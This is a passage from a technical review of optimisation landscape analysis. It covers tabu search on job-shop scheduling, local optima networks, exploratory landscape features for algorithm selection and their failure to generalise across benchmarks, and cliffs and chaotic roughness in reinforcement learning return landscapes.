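*Linking Search Space Structure, Run-Time Dynamics, and Problem Difficulty* (Watson, Whitley and Howe, 2011) summarises the group's later regressions, which did not sort the instances by backbone size. The number of optimal schedules, the backbone size and the average distance between local optima each explained between 22% and 54% of the variance in the logarithm of search cost. Correlation length and FDC explained even less, but the paper does not give their exact figures.

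Correlation length is somewhat informative about scheduling. Watson, Beck and colleagues cite earlier work by Mattfeld and colleagues, who found that it differed between random and workflow problems of the same size, and workflow problems are harder on average. But in preliminary experiments, the measures Mattfeld and colleagues introduced had only a weak influence on search effort among instances of the same size and type.

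Distance to the nearest optimal schedule was again the best feature that can be calculated without running tabu search. The first row of the next table gives the share of variance it explained at three problem sizes.

| Basis of the prediction | 6 jobs, 4 machines | 6 jobs, 6 machines | 10 jobs, 10 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from random local optima to nearest optimum | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
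| Distance from schedules that tabu search visits to nearest optimum | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Random-walk model of tabu search | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

Within each problem size, the first measure was least accurate on the hardest instances. With six jobs and six machines, the actual search effort was usually within a factor of ten of the prediction, but for a few instances it was off by more than a factor of 100. The second row shows that part of the error came from sampling random local optima, which are farther from the optimum than the solutions tabu search usually visits.

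For the third row, Watson and colleagues modelled the search as a walk along a line, where position is the distance to the nearest optimal schedule. The model also includes whether the last move went closer or farther away. They estimated the chance of each kind of move from runs of tabu search, then simulated the walk 10,000 times per instance to predict how long the search would take. The predicted and actual lengths differed by more than a factor of two in only 32 of the 2,000 smaller instances.

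The model helps to explain why the usual measures of ruggedness do so badly here. Local optima in job-shop problems are easy to escape, usually by making one or two worsening moves and then descending as normal. In one-million-step runs on problems with up to 100 jobs and 20 machines, tabu search was on average about two moves away from a local optimum. Because it moves from one local optimum to the next, how long it takes to find an optimal schedule depends mainly on the size of the region it has to explore and where the optimal schedules lie within it. One-step autocorrelation gives almost no information about either.

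None of the three rows can be used as a forecast on a new problem, because all of them require the complete set of optimal schedules, and the second and third also need data from tabu search itself. Even at ten jobs and ten machines, Watson and colleagues had to leave 8 of their 100 instances out of the first row because each had more than 50 million optimal schedules. The other two rows cover only 42 instances. The random-walk model did predict that a better starting schedule hardly helps tabu search unless it is already very close to an optimal one, and that the ban on undoing swaps should be as short as possible without letting the search cycle through the same schedules. Further experiments supported both predictions.

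### Local optima networks

Since a search like this moves between local optima, it makes sense to measure the connections between them as well, using a local optima network. Each node is a local optimum, and an edge runs from one node to another if a random change to the first, followed by a local search, can end at the second. The edge's weight is the probability that it does.

The network is an especially close model of iterated local search, which repeatedly makes a random change and then runs a local search. If the algorithm accepts only improvements, the edge weights give its waiting times. From an optimum with a 1% chance of reaching a better one, it needs 100 attempts on average. If we keep only the edges that lead to better optima, some nodes have no outgoing edges. Each of these is the bottom of a "funnel", a group of optima from which improvements lead to that node. An algorithm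 that enters a funnel ending at another optimum can improve many times and still never reach the global one.

Building a local optima network normally takes many local searches, which has made large tests impractical for problems with continuous variables. Mizuta, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Novelty-Based Generation of Continuous Landscapes with Diverse Local Optima Networks*, avoided these searches by using artificial landscapes made of overlapping bell-shaped hills, where the landscape's height at each point is that of the tallest hill there. Every local optimum is the centre of a hill, so they could list all the optima without searching. They also calculated the basins from the hills, and gradient-based search placed only 2% of starting points in a different basin in the median two-dimensional landscape and 0.07% in the median ten-dimensional one.

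They generated 10,020 landscapes for each of 2, 5 and 10 dimensions, using a method that favours landscapes with unusual networks. They ran two algorithms 31 times on each landscape. CMA-ES samples candidates from a normal distribution and adapts the distribution's position and shape to the better ones. Differential evolution creates new candidates by adding the difference between two members of its population to a third. A run succeeded if it came within 0.01 of the global optimum. They then trained a random forest (an average of many decision trees) on eight features of the network to predict the success rate and the average number of evaluations before a run converged or reached its limit. The table gives the share of variance explained on landscapes not used for fitting.

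| Dimensions | CMA-ES, success rate | Differential evolution, success rate | CMA-ES, convergence time | Differential evolution, convergence time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.15 |

The predictions of success are far better than any that correlation length achieved on scheduling. The most informative features were the total weight of the edges leading to the global optimum and the share of optima in its funnel. This fits the argument about basins that success depends on how easily a search can reach the best optimum. Convergence time differs from success because a run can converge quickly on an inferior optimum. The value of 0.15 for differential evolution in ten dimensions has a standard deviation of 0.26, so it may not differ from zero.

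Mizuta and colleagues attribute part of the improvement in higher dimensions to more success rates falling near zero or one, especially for differential evolution. The random forest then mostly had to separate easy landscapes from hard ones. The test landscapes were also not very independent of the ones used for fitting. For each number of dimensions, both sets came from a single run that made new landscapes by mutating copies of earlier ones, and the hills were always centred on the same points. A random forest can do well on a near-copy of a landscape it has already seen, so accuracy on unrelated problems could be considerably lower. The generator also cannot produce extremely rugged landscapes.

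In any case, computing these features takes too many evaluations for them to be used as a forecast. Estimating the network's edges takes up to 2.5 million evaluations in ten dimensions, while each optimiser run was limited to 10,000. With 2.5 million evaluations, someone could run CMA-ES 250 times and measure the success rate directly. The two most informative features also require knowing the global optimum, as FDC does.

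## Landscape features for choosing an optimisation algorithm

Researchers can calculate many landscape features from a few hundred sampled solutions, which takes far fewer evaluations than building a local optima network. They often use these features for algorithm selection, the task of choosing which optimisation algorithm to run on a particular problem. A model that makes this choice only has to predict which algorithm will find the best solution, not how good each algorithm's solution will be. Algorithm selection has produced the largest body of direct tests of landscape features, because researchers can check every choice by running all the algorithms.

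### How a model chooses an algorithm

Researchers run every algorithm in a portfolio on every problem in a collection. They also evaluate each problem at points spread across its search space, and compute features from the points' positions and values. They train a model, often a random forest, to predict each algorithm's result from these features. For a new problem, they compute the same features from a new sample and run the algorithm with the best predicted result.

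Suppose that CMA-ES usually beat differential evolution on past problems with negative dispersion, where the best sampled points lie close together, and usually lost to it on the others. The model would then choose CMA-ES for a new problem with negative dispersion. The choice depends partly on chance, because two samples of the same problem give slightly different features. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) therefore writes the features as $\phi_{p,\omega}$, where p is the problem and ω is the random seed that determines the sample.

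The most widely used features come from exploratory landscape analysis (ELA), which Mersmann and colleagues introduced in 2011. The flacco package offers 343 of them in 17 groups, according to the survey by Cenikj and colleagues. One group describes the distribution of the sampled values, such as how lopsided it is. Another comes from fitting simple formulas to the sample. A quadratic formula fits a smooth bowl almost perfectly but explains little of the variation in a landscape with many irregular peaks. Dispersion and information content each have their own group. Autocorrelation is not in the package, although Cenikj and colleagues describe it as easy to adapt to continuous variables. A test of ELA therefore tests a mixture of features, only some of which describe ruggedness.

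The usual baseline is the single best solver, which is the algorithm with the best average result on the training problems, used on every problem. A model can beat this baseline only if different algorithms perform best on different problems and the features help to tell those problems apart.

### The BBOB benchmark

Most studies use BBOB (Black-Box Optimization Benchmarking), a set of 24 classes of artificial functions with continuous variables. The algorithm tries to find a function's lowest value, and "black-box" means that it can evaluate solutions but has no formula for the function. In the simplest class, the sphere, the function is the squared distance from the optimum, while several other classes have many local optima.

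Each class has many instances of the same function, shifted, rotated or rescaled so that nobody can design an algorithm that does well only because the optimum is in a particular place. These instances therefore have similar landscapes, and a given algorithm usually does about equally well on all of them.

Researchers can test a model on BBOB in two ways. In instance hold-out, the model trains on some instances of all 24 classes and then chooses algorithms for other instances of the same classes. In class hold-out, it trains on 23 classes and chooses algorithms for the remaining one. Instance hold-out is more common, but only class hold-out resembles facing a new kind of problem.

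### Uninformative features that passed the test

In *The Pitfalls of Benchmarking in Algorithm Selection*, Petelin and Cenikj (2025) checked whether instance hold-out can distinguish useful features from useless ones. They used 15 five-variable instances of each BBOB class and a portfolio of five algorithms, including a genetic algorithm, differential evolution and CMA-ES. They ran each algorithm 30 times per instance, with 5,000 evaluations per run, and ranked the algorithms by the best value they found.

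They then trained random forests to predict these ranks from three sets of features. The first contained 85 ELA features from a sample of 1,250 points. The second contained 85 features designed to be uninformative. They made each of these by multiplying all the sampled values by a random constant, applying a random function such as a sine or square root, and taking a summary statistic such as the mean or median. The third set contained only the instance's class label.

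The measure of success was the pairwise ranking error, the share of algorithm pairs that the model put in the wrong order. Five algorithms make ten pairs, so an error of 0.1 means one wrong pair per problem. The table gives the approximate errors with instance hold-out.

| Basis of the prediction | Pairwise ranking error |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.5 |
| Average ranks on the training problems | 0.3 |
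| Uninformative features | 0.13 |
| ELA features | 0.10 |
| Class label alone | 0.05 |

The class label does not describe the landscape, yet predictions based on it had half the error of those based on the ELA features. The label works because the model can predict from how the algorithms ranked on other instances of the same class. Any feature that helps identify the class will lower the error in the same way. Petelin and Cenikj also trained models on one feature at a time, and found a strong correlation between how well a feature identified the class and how well the model using it ranked the algorithms.

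They compare this with a well-known image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the classifier had learned to detect snow.

The uninformative features depend only on the sampled values, not on where the points are. Shuffling the values among the points would make a smooth landscape extremely rugged but leave these features unchanged. They still achieved about 85% of the improvement that ELA features made over average ranks. A good result with instance hold-out is therefore very weak evidence that ruggedness affects which algorithm performs best.

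With class hold-out, the advantage disappeared. The models with ELA features, uninformative features and class labels all had about the same error as the average ranks, and only the random order was worse. This shows that instance hold-out can make features look useful when they would not help on a new class. Petelin and Cenikj warn, however, that their comparison cannot show that a set of features is uninformative, and the distribution of values might carry some information about a problem too.

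### Predicting the scale instead of the difficulty

Class hold-out can also give misleading results if researchers predict the wrong outcome. Many studies predict "target precision", the difference between the best value an algorithm found and the true optimum. Multiplying an objective by 1,000 makes every algorithm's target precision 1,000 times larger, but it doesn't make the problem harder or change the algorithms' ranking. BBOB classes have very different scales, so a model can predict target precision fairly well without any information about difficulty.

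Petelin and Cenikj tested a single feature, the highest sampled value minus the lowest. With class hold-out, a random forest using this feature predicted target precision with a squared error at least ten times smaller than that of a baseline that always predicted the average. When they used the same predictions to rank the five algorithms, the rankings were no better than those from average ranks, and the differences between the models were not statistically significant.

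A fair baseline for target precision would need to account for scale. Many ELA features also change when someone rescales the objective, so a model that uses them can get the same false advantage. Ranks avoid this, as do scores that compare each algorithm's result with the others' on the same problem.

### Four splits of 8,280 blended problems

One possible explanation for the failure with class hold-out is that 24 classes are too few to learn from. Cenikj, Petelin and colleagues (2025), in *Landscape Features in Single-Objective Continuous Optimization*, created more problems by blending BBOB functions. If f₁ and f₂ are two functions with minimum values f₁* and f₂*, and we shift f₂ so that both optima are in the same place, the blend is

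$$F(x)=\bigl(f_1(x)-f_1^*\bigr)^{\alpha}\bigl(f_2(x)-f_2^*\bigr)^{1-\alpha}$$

At a point where f₁ is 100 above its minimum and f₂ is 4 above its own, an equal blend has a value of 20. Three weights (0.25, 0.5 and 0.75), five instances and every ordered pair of classes give 8,280 problems. But blending A with B at a weight of 0.25 gives the same function as blending B with A at 0.75, except for the position of the optimum, so the set contains 828 different blends, each in ten versions.

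The algorithms were versions of differential evolution (DE) and particle swarm optimisation (PSO), in which a group of candidates moves through the search space towards good positions that its members have found. The score of an algorithm on a problem is

$$s=\frac{y-b}{w-b}$$

where y is the best value it found, and b and w are the best and worst of the results that the portfolio achieved from the same starting population. The score of a selection model is the average of one minus the difference in s between the algorithm it chose and the algorithm that did best. A model that always chose the best algorithm would score 1.

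Cenikj, Petelin and colleagues divided the problems into training and test sets in four ways. In the instance split, the training set contained four instances of every blend and the test set contained the fifth. The random split ignored classes and instances. In the third, every test problem blended a new class with one that appeared in training. In the fourth, both classes were new. The table shows how much the median score of the model with ELA features exceeded that of the single best solver.

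| Portfolio | Instance split | Random split | One parent class new | Both parent classes new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five DE and five PSO versions | 0.041 | 0.039 | 0.032 | −0.011 |
| Two DE and two PSO versions | 0.067 | 0.064 | 0.030 | −0.009 |
| Five DE versions | 0.032 | 0.033 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
| Five PSO versions | 0.011 | 0.007 | 0.001 | −0.004 |

Even the largest gain, 0.067, is less than 7% of the distance between always choosing the worst algorithm and always choosing the best. It came from the portfolio whose algorithms differed most in which problems they solved well, which is where selection can help most. Gains fell as the test problems became less like the training problems, and were close to zero or negative with two new parent classes. Runs with other evaluation budgets led to similar conclusions.

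The study also tested four newer kinds of features. One describes the shape of the sample using topology, and the other three come from neural networks. No model using these features, alone or combined with others, beat the single best solver on the hardest split. Combinations may help on easier tests. *Synergies of Deep and Classical Exploratory Landscape Features for Automated Algorithm Selection* (Seiler, Škvorc and colleagues, 2025) found that models using both ELA features and features from one of these networks did better than models using only one kind. On the blended problems, however, adding the same network's features to ELA made a negligible difference even on the instance split.

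### How closely features follow performance

To see why the models failed, Cenikj, Petelin and colleagues compared individual features with the scores of the four algorithms in the second portfolio. Every rank correlation between a feature and an algorithm's score was between −0.30 and 0.30, so no feature accounted for more than about 9% of the variance in ranks. A random forest can combine many weak features, but none of these features was strong on its own.

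These scores measure how an algorithm did compared with the rest of the portfolio. A feature could correlate weakly with them and still predict how hard a problem is for every algorithm. For example, if doubling the number of local optima made all four algorithms equally worse, the scores would stay the same. The result is therefore evidence against using ruggedness to choose an algorithm, but it is weaker evidence about whether ruggedness predicts difficulty.

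Some evidence also links information content to performance. One of the neural networks learned its features by predicting algorithms' results on 30,000 random functions, without using any ELA features. Many of the features it learned correlated strongly with information content and with the distribution of sampled values. This suggests that a measure related to ruggedness was useful for predicting performance on those random functions. However, the network's features did not beat the baseline on blends of new classes.

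For each pair of 1,000 blended problems, Cenikj, Petelin and colleagues calculated how similar the two problems were across all the features in a set, and how similar the four algorithms' scores on them were. If the features captured what affects the algorithms' performance, pairs with more similar features would also have more similar scores. This pattern was clear only when feature similarity exceeded 0.98, where 1 is the maximum. The median similarity for ELA features was 0.89. A model could therefore predict the right algorithm for a new problem from a near copy of it, but problems that were only moderately similar provided little information.

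### Are the benchmarks too small and too alike?

The small sample might be part of the problem. The blended problems had ten variables and the sample had 50 points per variable, or only 500 points. However, Cenikj, Petelin and colleagues cite an earlier study whose models also failed on new classes, even though it used 1,000 points per variable.

A more serious objection concerns the choice of benchmark. With class hold-out on BBOB, a model has dozens of features but only 23 kinds of function to learn from. It might fail even if some features were informative, because many chance patterns would fit 23 examples equally well. Petelin and Cenikj agree that BBOB's problems are too few and too different from one another for class hold-out to be a good test. Cenikj, Petelin and colleagues suggest that it may be impossible to measure generalisation properly with existing benchmarks, because one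 kind of test may be trivially easy and the other extremely hard.

Blending increases the number of problems but may not add much variety. Other studies that Cenikj, Petelin and colleagues cite found that the blends' ELA features fall in similar ranges to those of the original BBOB functions. A better test would include problems from outside BBOB, especially real-world ones.

### Robots and drones

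Cenikj, Tuba and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Evaluating Real-World Generalizability of Algorithm Selection Models*. They used BBOB, a second artificial benchmark, CEC, with 47 problems, and two sets of applied problems. One set involves optimising the movements of a robot that has to visit between two and eight positions, and the other involves planning a drone's path around 5 to 20 obstacles. Each applied set had four settings, with 100 random instances per setting.

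They trained random forests on 62 ELA features to choose among eight algorithms, then tested the models on the other benchmarks. The baseline was again the algorithm with the best average on the training benchmark. They also compared large and small samples, and tried rescaling only the values, both the variables and the values, or neither. The next table lists the transfers that beat the baseline.

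| Variables per problem | Successful transfers |
|---|---|
| 6 | CEC to drones, by up to 0.8 without rescaling and by 0.1 to 0.4 with it; robots or drones to BBOB and CEC, by very little |
| 12 | CEC to drones, with all versions of the features; BBOB to drones, without rescaling |
| 18 | CEC to drones; robots to BBOB and CEC; BBOB to drones, with a small sample and no rescaling |
| 24 and 30 | Models trained on robots, by about 0.1 to 0.2; BBOB to robots, slightly, with a small sample and rescaling |

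Most other transfers failed. Four benchmarks give 12 possible transfers, and with five problem sizes and six versions of the features there are 360 combinations, so some would probably succeed by luck. The transfer from CEC to drones is more convincing because it worked at three problem sizes.

The baseline's choice of algorithm may explain much of that success. With 6, 12 or 18 variables, the EBOwithCMAR algorithm was best on BBOB and CEC, but other algorithms were best on the drone problems. Scores range from 0 to 1, so where the model beat the baseline by 0.8, the baseline scored at most 0.2. Its algorithm must have been one of the worst available for those problems, and almost any other would have done better. With 24 or 30 variables, the EA4eig algorithm was best on BBOB, CEC and the drone problems. The baseline's algorithm was then a good choice for drones too, and there was no successful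 transfer from CEC to drones.

Choosing a better algorithm is useful whatever the reason, but someone who knew these results could do well on drone problems without computing any features. EA4eig was the best algorithm on average at every size except six variables, where it came second by only 0.012. To show that features help, a model that uses them would have to beat a default algorithm like EA4eig, chosen for its results across several benchmarks.

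Many models almost always chose the same algorithm. On problems with six variables, models trained on BBOB chose EBOwithCMAR 90% of the time, and models trained on drones chose their own benchmark's best algorithm 96% of the time. When one algorithm performs best on most of the training problems, always choosing it gives a low training error, so the model becomes almost identical to the baseline.

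Differences between the benchmarks also made transfer harder. Cenikj, Tuba and colleagues paired problems from two benchmarks to minimise the total distance between the features of paired problems. If the benchmarks had similar features, many pairs would contain one problem from each. For problems with 30 variables, the number of these mixed pairs reached 69% of the maximum for BBOB and CEC, but was close to zero for many combinations that included robots or drones. Rescaling made the benchmarks overlap more but reduced the gain from transferring from CEC to drones with six variables, so overlap in features is not sufficient for successful transfer.

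Results were better when the models were trained on all four benchmarks together. Every model then beat the baseline, and Cenikj, Tuba and colleagues see this as a direction for future work. However, the pooled test is much easier than the transfer tests. The researchers kept only one instance of each BBOB and CEC problem but do not mention reducing the applied sets. If they used all 800 applied problems, those made up more than 90% of the data, and nearly every test problem had closely related problems in the training set. The best algorithm also differed between benchmarks at some sizes, so a model could improve its results just by identifying which benchmark a problem came from, which would be the same shortcut as the class label on BBOB.

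The pooled result supports a limited use of landscape features. A company that plans drone flights every day could train a model on its own past problems and use it on similar ones. In their survey, Cenikj and colleagues similarly warn practitioners not to expect good results on unseen kinds of problems, and say that they may need to retrain a model for the kind of problem they have.

The evaluations used for sampling could still cancel out the benefit. In the robot and drone study, the large sample had 10,000 points, while each algorithm had 20,000 evaluations for a problem with six variables and 4,000 for one with 30. Sampling a 30-variable problem therefore took two and a half times as many evaluations as optimising it. Even the small sample, with 50 points per variable, took 1,500 evaluations for such a problem, more than a third of a run. A fair comparison would let the single best solver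 use those evaluations to continue its search.

### Features from an algorithm's own run

Trajectory features, which come from the solutions an algorithm visits, avoid much of this work. Researchers only have to run an algorithm briefly, and if the model then chooses the same algorithm, the run can continue. These features might also be more informative because they describe the part of the landscape that the algorithm searches. However, researchers can use them to forecast only the rest of a run.

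Some researchers describe a trajectory by computing ordinary ELA features from the visited points. A simpler method, DynamoRep, records the minimum, maximum, mean and standard deviation of every variable and of the objective at each iteration. For d variables and b iterations this gives 4b(d + 1) numbers, or 308 for ten variables and seven iterations. Probing trajectories are simpler still, because they contain only the sequence of objective values.

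In *On the Utility of Probing Trajectories for Algorithm-Selection*, Renau and Hart (2024) tested probing trajectories for choosing among CMA-ES, DE and PSO, using five ten-variable instances of each BBOB class. Each generation, or round of new candidates, took 10 evaluations for CMA-ES, 30 for DE and 40 for PSO. The table compares some of their results with those from ten ELA features.

| Input to the model | Evaluations needed | Median accuracy |
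|---|---|---|
| ELA features, smaller sample | 300 | 90% |
| ELA features, larger sample | 500 | 90.8% |
| PSO, two generations | 80 | 90.8% |
| PSO, seven generations | 280 | 100% |
| All three algorithms, three generations each | 240 | 99.8% |

Probing trajectories matched the accuracy of the larger ELA sample with less than a sixth of the evaluations, and slightly longer trajectories almost always led to the correct choice of algorithm. However, Renau and Hart used only instance hold-out, and they labelled every instance of a class with the algorithm that did best on that class. A model could therefore reach 100% accuracy by recognising the class and looking up its label. The results may only show that trajectories are very good at identifying the 24 functions.

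Earlier evidence was mixed. Renau and Hart describe work by Jankovic and colleagues, who predicted the performance of CMA-ES from its internal settings and ELA features of its trajectory. The results were encouraging, but ELA features from a sample of the whole search space predicted performance better. In their survey, Cenikj and colleagues do not recommend one kind of trajectory feature over another because, they note, nobody has yet compared them comprehensively.

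*Algorithm Selection with Probing Trajectories* (2025) reports the harder test, with whole classes held out. The models used trajectories from two generations of CMA-ES. Only two, a neural network designed for sequences and a classifier called Summary, learned to do more than give the most common answer in the training data. They were right at least 90% of the time on 11 of the 24 functions. But every model in the study had an accuracy below 10% on at least five functions, much worse than choosing among three algorithms at random.

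In Renau and Hart's data, CMA-ES was the best algorithm on exactly 11 of the 24 functions, so a model that always chose CMA-ES would be right on those 11. If the later study used the same correct answers, its two best models were highly accurate on no more functions than this trivial rule, although not necessarily on the same ones.

Longer trajectories might do better on new classes. In Renau and Hart's experiments, two generations of CMA-ES took only 20 evaluations, and CMA-ES trajectories usually gave the lowest accuracy of the three algorithms, even when only instances were held out. A stronger test would hold out whole classes, use several generations of PSO or of all three algorithms, and compare the results with the single best solver.

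## Cliffs in the return landscape of reinforcement learning

The benchmark problems in algorithm selection rarely have more than a few dozen variables. A policy in deep reinforcement learning is a neural network with thousands of parameters or more, so nobody can sample its whole return landscape. Researchers can still measure the return near the policies that a training run visits and check whether the landscape's shape there predicts what the next updates will do.

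Policy gradient methods estimate the direction in parameter space in which expected return rises fastest, and take a step that way. The estimate holds only close to the current policy. If return rises for a short distance and then drops sharply, a step that is slightly too long makes the policy much worse. Practitioners had long suspected that such cliffs cause the sudden losses of return that are common in training. In *Cliff Diving*, Sullivan, Terry and colleagues (2022) wrote that they knew of no academic work that directly supported this idea, and they looked for cliffs themselves.

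### Drawing the landscape around a policy

The researchers used 27 standard environments, or simulated tasks: five simple control problems, ten physics simulations and 12 Atari video games. In each, they trained a policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method, and took the best checkpoint, a saved copy of the network's parameters. They then varied the parameters along two random directions to form a grid, usually 31 by 31, and estimated the return at each point by running the altered policy for at least 200,000 steps.

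Environments considered easy had large, smooth peaks. Games that rarely give rewards had landscapes that were mostly flat or very spiky. Sullivan and colleagues repeated the plots 18 times for four environments, training a new policy each time, and the plots looked very similar.

This looks like a link between ruggedness and difficulty, but both were judged informally, ruggedness by eye and difficulty largely by reputation. The plots also show the landscape where training ended, so they could not have been used to predict how training would turn out. Some of the spikes may be noise. In Montezuma's Revenge, one of the games with rare rewards, the standard error of a point averaged 65% of the mean return.

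Training updates follow the gradient, so measuring return in random directions gives little information about training. Sullivan and colleagues took checkpoints at regular intervals during training and estimated the gradient at each one from a million steps of experience. They scaled every gradient to the same length and measured the return at 30 points along it, with extra points close to the start. Return often changed much faster along the gradient than in random directions, and they found occasional cliffs in almost every environment.

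### The cliff test

A cliff in a plot might be an artefact of the scale, since a gradual slope looks steep if the plot covers a wide enough distance. To test whether cliffs affect training, Sullivan and colleagues selected 12 cliff checkpoints and 12 others. A checkpoint counted as a cliff if return fell by at least half within a distance of 0.04 along the scaled gradient, and the fall was at least a quarter of the range of returns in that environment's plot. If returns ranged from 0 to 1,000, a fall from 600 to 280 would qualify, but a fall from 400 to 180 would not, because it is less than a quarter of the range. They chose the other 12 arbitrarily from the checkpoints that did not meet both conditions.

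They trained from each checkpoint for 2,048 steps, enough for only a few updates, and compared the return over 1,000 episodes before and after this training. They did this ten times per checkpoint with PPO and with advantage actor-critic (A2C), an older policy gradient method. They also varied the learning rate, which scales the size of each update, and the number of steps of experience per update. The table gives the average change in return.

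| Steps per update | Learning rate | A2C, cliff | A2C, other | PPO, cliff | PPO, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.000001 | −0.3% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 128 | 0.0001 | −4% | 2.3% | −0.01% | −0.03% |
| 128 | 0.01 | −0.3% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| 128 | 0.5 | −8.5% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2,048 | 0.000001 | −0.5% | 0.2% | −0.1% | −0.4% |
| 2,048 | 0.0001 | −7.0% | 4.4% | −0.2% | −0.1% |
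| 2,048 | 0.01 | −3.9% | 2.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2,048 | 0.5 | −3.6% | −0.3% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

A2C did worse from cliffs than from other checkpoints in all eight settings, by about five percentage points on average. The eight comparisons use the same 24 checkpoints, so they are not independent, and the table has no error bars. Even the largest loss, 8.5%, is much smaller than the 50% drop that defines a cliff. A loss of that size would arise if about one trial in six lost half its return and the rest stayed the same. The losses are probably this small because a gradient estimated from a few thousand steps often points in a different direction from one estimated from a million.

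Raising the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.0001 made A2C's losses at cliffs more than ten times larger. There was no steady trend at higher rates. The losses shrank at 0.01, and at 0.5 they were the largest of all with short batches but not with long ones. If A2C was stepping over an edge, the loss should depend in some regular way on the length of the step, so this irregularity weakens the evidence for that explanation.

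Sullivan and colleagues conclude that PPO avoids the cliffs. However, PPO's return hardly changed at either cliff or non-cliff checkpoints, while A2C's rose by up to 4.4% at non-cliff checkpoints. PPO may therefore have avoided large drops only because its updates barely changed the policy. Distinguishing between these explanations would require comparing updates that moved the policy equally far. Based on the averages in the table, A2C's updates would still increase return overall unless about a third or more of all checkpoints were cliffs.

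### Did the cliffs predict the losses?

The researchers labelled the checkpoints before running the updates, so the labels could serve as forecasts. But each label is a measurement of return a short way along the gradient, roughly where the update was going to take the policy. Labelling a checkpoint is therefore closer to trying out the update in advance than to inferring its result from a general property of the landscape. Labelling also took far more steps than the training it was meant to forecast. One line search took about seven million, over 3,000 times as many.

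The two groups of checkpoints could also differ in other ways. The rule favours good policies because, where the lowest return is zero, a policy that scores less than a quarter of the range cannot lose enough to qualify as a cliff. A policy with a high return can also lose more and gain less from any update, whether or not there is a cliff nearby. The mix of environments may have differed too, since the most extreme cliffs occurred in fairly easy ones such as balancing a pole on a cart. Because Sullivan and colleagues gave all gradients the same length, a distance of 0.04 could correspond to many real updates in one environment and to a fraction of one in another.

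The experiment shows that some cliffs can hurt A2C over a few updates. It doesn't show that finding cliffs predicts the outcome better than a simpler method would, because it lacked a baseline such as a forecast from the starting return and the environment. Sullivan and colleagues call the comparison with PPO preliminary, note that many of their settings were not well tuned, and leave open how often cliffs matter in ordinary training.

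### Why cliffs arise

When a policy balances a pole on a cart, a small change in the policy can remove most of its return. Suppose that each step multiplies the pole's lean by a number g, which depends on the policy's parameters. The lean starts at 0.001, the episode ends when the lean reaches 1 or after 1,000 steps, and the policy earns one point per step. If g is below about 1.007, the policy earns all 1,000 points. At g = 1.01 the pole falls after about 694 steps, and at g = 1.05 after about 142. If pushing the cart less hard earned slightly more reward per step but increased g, the gradient for a policy below the 1.007 threshold would point towards the drop in return.

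The return drops here because a small difference grows exponentially. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) develops a theory of this effect for chaotic systems, in which almost any small difference grows this way. Two states that start a small distance $\delta$ apart are about $\delta e^{\lambda t}$ apart after $t$ steps, where $\lambda$ is the maximal Lyapunov exponent. A small change in a policy's parameters has a similar effect, because it slightly alters the first action and therefore everything that follows.

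Discounting works against this growth. Policy gradient methods usually weight a reward t steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. The difference between two trajectories outgrows the discounting if

$$\lambda>-\ln\gamma$$

Wang and colleagues give 0.99 as the most common value of γ, which puts the threshold at about 0.01. A system exceeds this threshold if small differences double in fewer than 69 steps.

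To see what happens then, consider two deterministic policies whose parameters differ by δ. Their trajectories stay close until $\delta e^{\lambda t}$ is about 1, which takes $\ln(1/\delta)/\lambda$ steps. After that they have little to do with each other. The share of the total discount weight that remains at that point is γ raised to the number of steps elapsed, which works out at $\delta^{\alpha}$ with

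$$\alpha=\frac{-\ln\gamma}{\lambda}$$

Wang and colleagues prove that the return J satisfies $|J(\theta')-J(\theta)|\le C\,\|\theta'-\theta\|^{\alpha}$ for nearby parameters and some constant C. This property is called Hölder continuity, with exponent α. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.1, α is about 0.1, and a parameter change of one part in a million can affect a quarter of the discounted return. Halving that change reduces the effect by only 7%. The ratio of the change in return to the change in parameters can therefore grow without limit as the parameter change shrinks, so the landscape is continuous but may have no gradient to follow.

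The theorem limits how rough the landscape can be, but does not prove that every chaotic task reaches the limit. If every state has the same cost, for example, the landscape is flat however chaotic the dynamics are. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the limit is exact. They also note that the return is differentiable when episodes have a finite length and the dynamics are smooth. This helps little in practice, because with the values above the slope can grow by a factor of about 10³⁹ over 1,000 steps, and a slope that steep describes the return only over an immeasurably small distance.

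### Measuring roughness on three control tasks

To estimate α at a given policy, Wang and colleagues add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the parameters many times and calculate the variance of the return. They repeat this for several values of σ and fit a straight line to

$$\ln \mathrm{Var}_\sigma(J)\approx \text{constant}+2\alpha\ln\sigma$$

A slope close to 2 indicates a smooth landscape, and a clearly smaller slope indicates that return has no gradient there. The method needs accurate returns because evaluation noise adds variance that does not shrink with σ, which flattens the line and makes a smooth landscape look rough. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by switching off the policy's randomness and fixing the starting state.

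They applied the method to three tasks at randomly drawn parameters, with γ = 0.9. For an inverted pendulum, which is not chaotic, the slope was 1.98. For the acrobot, a two-link pendulum with a motor at the middle joint, α was about 0.43, so reducing σ tenfold would reduce the variance about sevenfold instead of a hundredfold. For the hopper, a one-legged robot, the slope was also far below 2. Plots of the hopper's return along the gradient were almost straight at γ = 0.8, irregular at 0.9 and without any visible trend at 0.99, as the theory predicts.

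These experiments provide little evidence about training failure, because Wang and colleagues did not train any policies in them. They argue that rough landscapes partly explain why the acrobot is difficult for policy gradient methods, but their evidence is one chaotic task with a reputation for being hard. Sullivan and colleagues place a version of the acrobot, with a different reward, among their easiest environments. Policy gradient methods also regularly learn to control the hopper.

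Chaos can also persist after training. Young and Pugeault, in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), measured Lyapunov exponents for the rewards of trained policies, using three training runs per combination of policy and environment and 20 starting states per run. The exponents were positive for a simulated walker that had to stand, walk or run, and for a simulated cheetah that had to run. Young and Pugeault perturbed the state, not the parameters, so they did not directly measure the return landscape. But since trained policies can have positive exponents, a positive exponent alone is not enough to predict which runs will fail.

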